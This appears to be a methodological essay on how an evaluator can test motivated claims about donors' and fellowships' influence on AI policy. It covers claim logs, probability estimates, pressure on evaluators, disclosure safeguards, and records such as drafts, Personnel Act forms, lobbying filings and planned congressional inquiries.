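Few witnesses to AI policymaking are neutral, so an evaluator, such as a researcher whom a donor hires to find out what its grants achieved, has to work with motivated claims. These claims are most useful for finding documents that could confirm or refute them.

### Logging and testing a claim

The evaluator can take each claim through six steps:

1. Copy the claim in the speaker's own words, and note the speaker, the audience, the date, what the speaker gains from being believed, and the original source.
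2. Note which link between donor and law the claim asserts: the money, the placement, the work, the change to a text, its adoption, or the counterfactual.
3. Merge copies, so that each original source has one entry.
4. Restate the claim so that a document could confirm or refute it, and write down beforehand what each result would look like.
5. Search for the document, and record the searches that fail.
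6. Estimate the influence twice, with and without the motivated claims, and report both ranges.

The log should record each claim's audience because groups describe themselves differently to donors and to reporters. It should also record the date, which helps show what the speaker could have known and whether critics had already attacked the group.

Copies of an article are easy to miss when their titles differ. *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?* (Shaw, 2026), published in ProPublica, describes how hard it had become to get records from federal agencies. A week later Government Executive ran the same article as *Getting a simple FOIA request from OPM shouldn’t be this hard*, so a search finds two headlines for one reporter's account.

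Restating a claim so that it can be checked usually narrows it. "The network took over Washington" can't be checked against a document, so an evaluator might restate it as "the clause first appears in a file that the fellow sent." If the narrow version is false, the speaker may still be right about something broader, so the log should include the original wording beside the restatement.

### A completed entry

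The fellowship, the federal department and the rule in this entry are all invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Our fellow wrote the incident-reporting clause in the department's AI rule" |
| Speaker and audience | The fellowship's director, writing to donors |
| Date | January 2025, two months after the department issued the rule |
| Interest | Raising money |
| Original source | The director's letter |
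| Copies | A hostile newsletter and a senator's speech, which quote the letter and add nothing |
| Link asserted | The fellow's work changed a text |
| Documents to find | The fellow's assignment agreement; drafts from before and after the fellow arrived |
| Would confirm it | No such clause in the earlier drafts, and the clause in a file the fellow sent |
| Would refute it | The clause in a draft from before the fellow arrived |
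| Found | An agreement assigning the fellow to the rule from June 3, 2024; a May 20 draft with the clause and a 30-day deadline; a July 8 draft with a 15-day deadline |
| Not found | Any record of who changed the deadline |
| Result | The fellow did not write the clause, but may have shortened the deadline |

The evaluator now has to estimate the chance that the fellow shortened the deadline. Several other people worked on the rule that summer, so from the documents alone the evaluator puts it between 10% and 30%. The letter adds only a little evidence, because a director might well say the fellow wrote the clause if the fellow had shortened the deadline, but might also say so if the fellow had only attended meetings. If the letter's likelihood ratio is between 1 and 2, the range becomes 10% to 46%.

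The evaluator reports both ranges, so readers can see that the top 16 points depend on a fundraiser's claim. If the evaluator had treated the newsletter and the speech as separate sources, each with a ratio of up to 2, the upper figure would have been 77%. The evaluation needs a separate entry for whether the department would have chosen 15 days without the fellow.

### Three simpler policies

Discarding every motivated claim would save an evaluator time and remove many exaggerations. But it would also remove true disclosures, such as RAND's admission that it recommended some provisions of Biden's AI order and OpenAI's complaint about who funded an NBC reporter.

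An evaluator who averages the accusers' and insiders' estimates assumes that their biases are equal and opposite. Suppose an accuser says there is a 90% chance that a fellowship changed a law, and the fellowship tells a reporter 10%, so the average is 50%. If the evaluator instead uses the fellowship's letter to donors, which implies 80%, the average rises to 85%, although the evidence about the law is the same. With the letter, both sides are exaggerating in the same direction. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, because an accuser can move the average by 20 points by raising an estimate from 60% to 100% without any new evidence.

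Using claims only as leads to records works much better, and the procedure above mostly does this. But some influence leaves no record. If four of ten claims are true and only two of those four left documents, an evaluator who counts only documented influence will report two successes instead of four. Doubling the count would correct this, but the evaluator would have to know that half of all real influence leaves a record, and nobody knows what the share is.

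The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample either. An adviser on loan to a federal agency has a written agreement, while a chief executive who phones the president may leave no record an evaluator can obtain. Counting documents would therefore tend to overstate the influence of fellowships relative to that of companies. To account for this, unverified claims stay in the log and carry a small weight in the second range.

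### The evaluator's own interests

Evaluators are also interested parties. Much of the published assessment of safety groups comes from people who work for their donors or move in the same circles. Coefficient Giving judges its own grantees, and Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to the donors it advises. The outside analysis of ControlAI appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. An evaluator who works for an industry group would also have a conflict of interest, but in the opposite direction.

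Evaluators often report pressure from clients. For *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) sent an anonymous survey to a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association. Of those who replied, 42% said that someone with a stake in an evaluation had pressed them to misrepresent its findings, usually to make the results look better. They believed the pressure led to misrepresentation in 16% of the cases.

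Only 37% of the sample replied, and people who had faced pressure may have been more willing to answer. But even if none of the people who didn't reply had faced pressure, about one in six members sampled would have.

Pressure on evaluators usually comes from the client. *Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators than Others?* (2017) compares surveys from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, all of which identify the person who commissioned the evaluation as the main source of influence. According to figures quoted in Social Science Space (2016), among evaluators who had faced pressure, 70% of the Americans, 49% of the Germans and 90% of the Swiss had faced it in more than one evaluation.

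These surveys cover evaluators of all kinds, so the rate among those who study political advocacy could be higher or lower. They also rely on evaluators' own accounts, and an evaluator may prefer blaming a client to admitting that a draft was poor. Pleger and Sager (2018), in *Betterment, undermining, support and distortion*, point out that pressure can be positive as well as negative. A grantee who corrects a wrong date, for example, improves the report. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) similarly argues that evaluators should be open to feedback, but that clients should never ask them to distort their findings.

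In AI policy, it is less obvious which result a client would consider good. A finding that grants changed a law would please other donors, but opponents could quote it as proof of capture, as some already do with RAND's remarks about its own work. A finding that the grants changed nothing would protect the donor from that accusation, but it might end the grantee's funding and embarrass whoever approved the grant.

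Both results may therefore go unpublished. Suppose evaluators complete twelve studies, of which three find large influence, five find modest influence and four find none. If they publish all the modest findings but only one of each other kind, five of the seven published studies (71%) will report modest influence, compared with 42% of all the completed studies. Readers might take the agreement among the published studies as a sign that the evaluators are reliable, when it results from selective publication.

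### Four possible safeguards

An evaluator can publish a protocol before opening any files, listing the claims, the documents to look for and the definition of a match. Without that definition, a hostile reader could count every loose match between Jeff Alstott's testimony and Biden's order, and a friendly one could demand identical wording. A protocol doesn't help if the donor picked an easy question. Archives also contain surprises, so the evaluator needs to be able to add tests later and label them as additions.

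Reviewers chosen by critics would look for omissions that a sympathetic reviewer might miss. But the critics disagree with one another, so David Sacks and AlgorithmWatch would choose very different people. Some reviewers would also gain from rejecting any report that cleared the donors. The evaluator could invite several reviewers, print their comments in full and give none of them a veto.

Unwelcome results are harder to suppress if the contract requires the evaluator to publish by a fixed date, whatever the findings. But a group that can't stop publication has reason to hand over fewer documents, and a donor can avoid the risk of unwelcome results by not commissioning a study. If donors publicly listed evaluations when they commissioned them, readers could at least count the ones that were never published.

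Disclosing who paid is the easiest safeguard and probably the weakest. Readers learn that the evaluator had a reason to favour somebody, but not whether this changed the result. The disclosure should cover past jobs and pending grant applications as well as the fee, since an evaluator hoping for a contract from the donor has much the same interest as one who already has a contract.

None of these is likely to remove the pressure. Just under a third of the pressured evaluators in Morris and Clark's survey believed anything could have prevented it. The pressured evaluators were least satisfied when someone changed a report without their consent, and a contract can forbid such changes. Control of the final text and a duty to publish therefore seem more valuable than disclosure alone.

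### Which records would help most

Dated drafts would help most, because they can show whether a clause existed before an adviser suggested it, but they are among the hardest records to get. The White House drafts of Biden's AI order are presidential records, which the public can't request until January 20, 2030, according to the Biden Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though the library may open some earlier. Congress may be able to get them sooner, since the National Archives also handles congressional requests. Copies that officials sent to departments such as Commerce may count as agency records, which anyone can request now. But agencies may withhold drafts and internal advice under an exemption for their deliberations, so most departments would be less helpful than the one in the invented entry.

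Congressional offices don't have to answer such requests, but whoever sends them proposed language can keep a copy. Donors could require grantees to save every proposed clause with its date and the name of the office that received it, and to show these files to an evaluator in confidence. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy could then have supported his claim that three offices accepted his group's edits without publicly naming the offices. The evaluator would still need to ask the offices whether anyone else had proposed the same edits.

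Personnel Act agreements are easier to obtain but show less. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined four agencies, all of which used a standard form, Optional Form 69. It records the organisations involved, the reason for the assignment, the position description and who pays. The form can show that a borrowed employee's job was AI policy, but not what that person changed. None of the four agencies gave borrowed staff the formal performance reviews that permanent employees receive, so there may be no later record of what they did.

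GAO also notes that a participant should have worked for the home organisation in a career position for at least 90 days before the assignment. An evaluator can check the dates to see whether a nonprofit hired someone shortly before lending them to the government.

Requests for these forms should go to the agency that borrowed the person. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the programme, can't count the assignments. The Department of Energy reported 53 outside participants to GAO between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, while OPM's database showed one. GAO recommended that OPM collect complete figures. OPM rejects the recommendation in the *Appendix* to its 2026 budget documents and plans no corrective action.

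Senator Ted Cruz's July 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, is a good model for a request because it asked for each borrowed person's AI-related work and written agreement. A member of the public should probably ask for less in a single request. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information* reports that federal requests are at a record high and backlogs are large, partly because of voluminous and repetitive requests. Agencies are also short of staff. Shaw reported from government data that more than 600 federal information specialists have resigned or lost their jobs since the second Trump administration began. A request for one named person's form is more likely to succeed than a request for everything about AI fellows.

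Registered federal lobbyists file public reports every quarter listing which bills they worked on and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to name individual officials or reveal the wording they proposed, and unpaid advice or a fellowship may not appear at all. The reports are most useful for checking dates. If a group first reports work on a bill three months after a clause appeared in it, its claim to have written the clause looks doubtful.

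Campaign filings show who had money at stake, but the names need checking. Transformer found that Perplexity, an AI company barred from election spending as a government contractor, had given $100,000 to Leading the Future through a separate entity, Perplex AI. Totals can also mix opposing sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. It lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors, although Anthropic gave to the safety side.

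### Inquiries planned for January 2027

Congressional committees can subpoena documents that agencies and companies would refuse to give a researcher. Democrats take control of both chambers and their committees when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries lawmakers have announced. The latest entries, from late November, concern Nvidia. After the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants answers about Nvidia's compliance with export controls, and some Republicans have asked which officials advised its board.

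If investigators also obtain Nvidia's messages to Congress and the White House, an evaluator could test the claim that its lobbying defeated the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg may face questions too. Before the election, *Corporate America's Trump trap* (Basu, 2026) named him among the AI leaders likely to come under scrutiny for pressing Trump to back off safety regulation. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats had also been asking the White House about an AI framework it was keeping secret. Drafts of that framework could show whose advice the administration took.

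Some lawmakers have already told people to keep their records. On November 12, House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026) announced letters to more than 30 recipients. The letters to agencies warn that the duty to preserve records covers official communications on personal property and in encrypted messaging apps, where evidence of informal influence might otherwise disappear. Six days later, Robert Garcia, the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee, sent 12 similar notices on subjects including corporate conduct. In *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats*, Stevenson (2026) notes that such letters do not establish wrongdoing.

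An evaluator should also record the investigators' own interests. Goldstein (2026) reports in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* that members of the commission drafting the Democratic Party's AI policy received outsized support from industry groups. Hendrix and Jackson sort the planned inquiries under headings such as chips, data centres and White House ties to industry, with no heading for safety groups or their donors. The new documents may therefore reveal far more about companies' influence than about the donors'.

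Cruz, who asked for many of the records on the donors' side, will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January. Before then, an evaluator could ask his staff for any replies to his 2024 letters to RAND, the National Science Foundation and the Justice Department.
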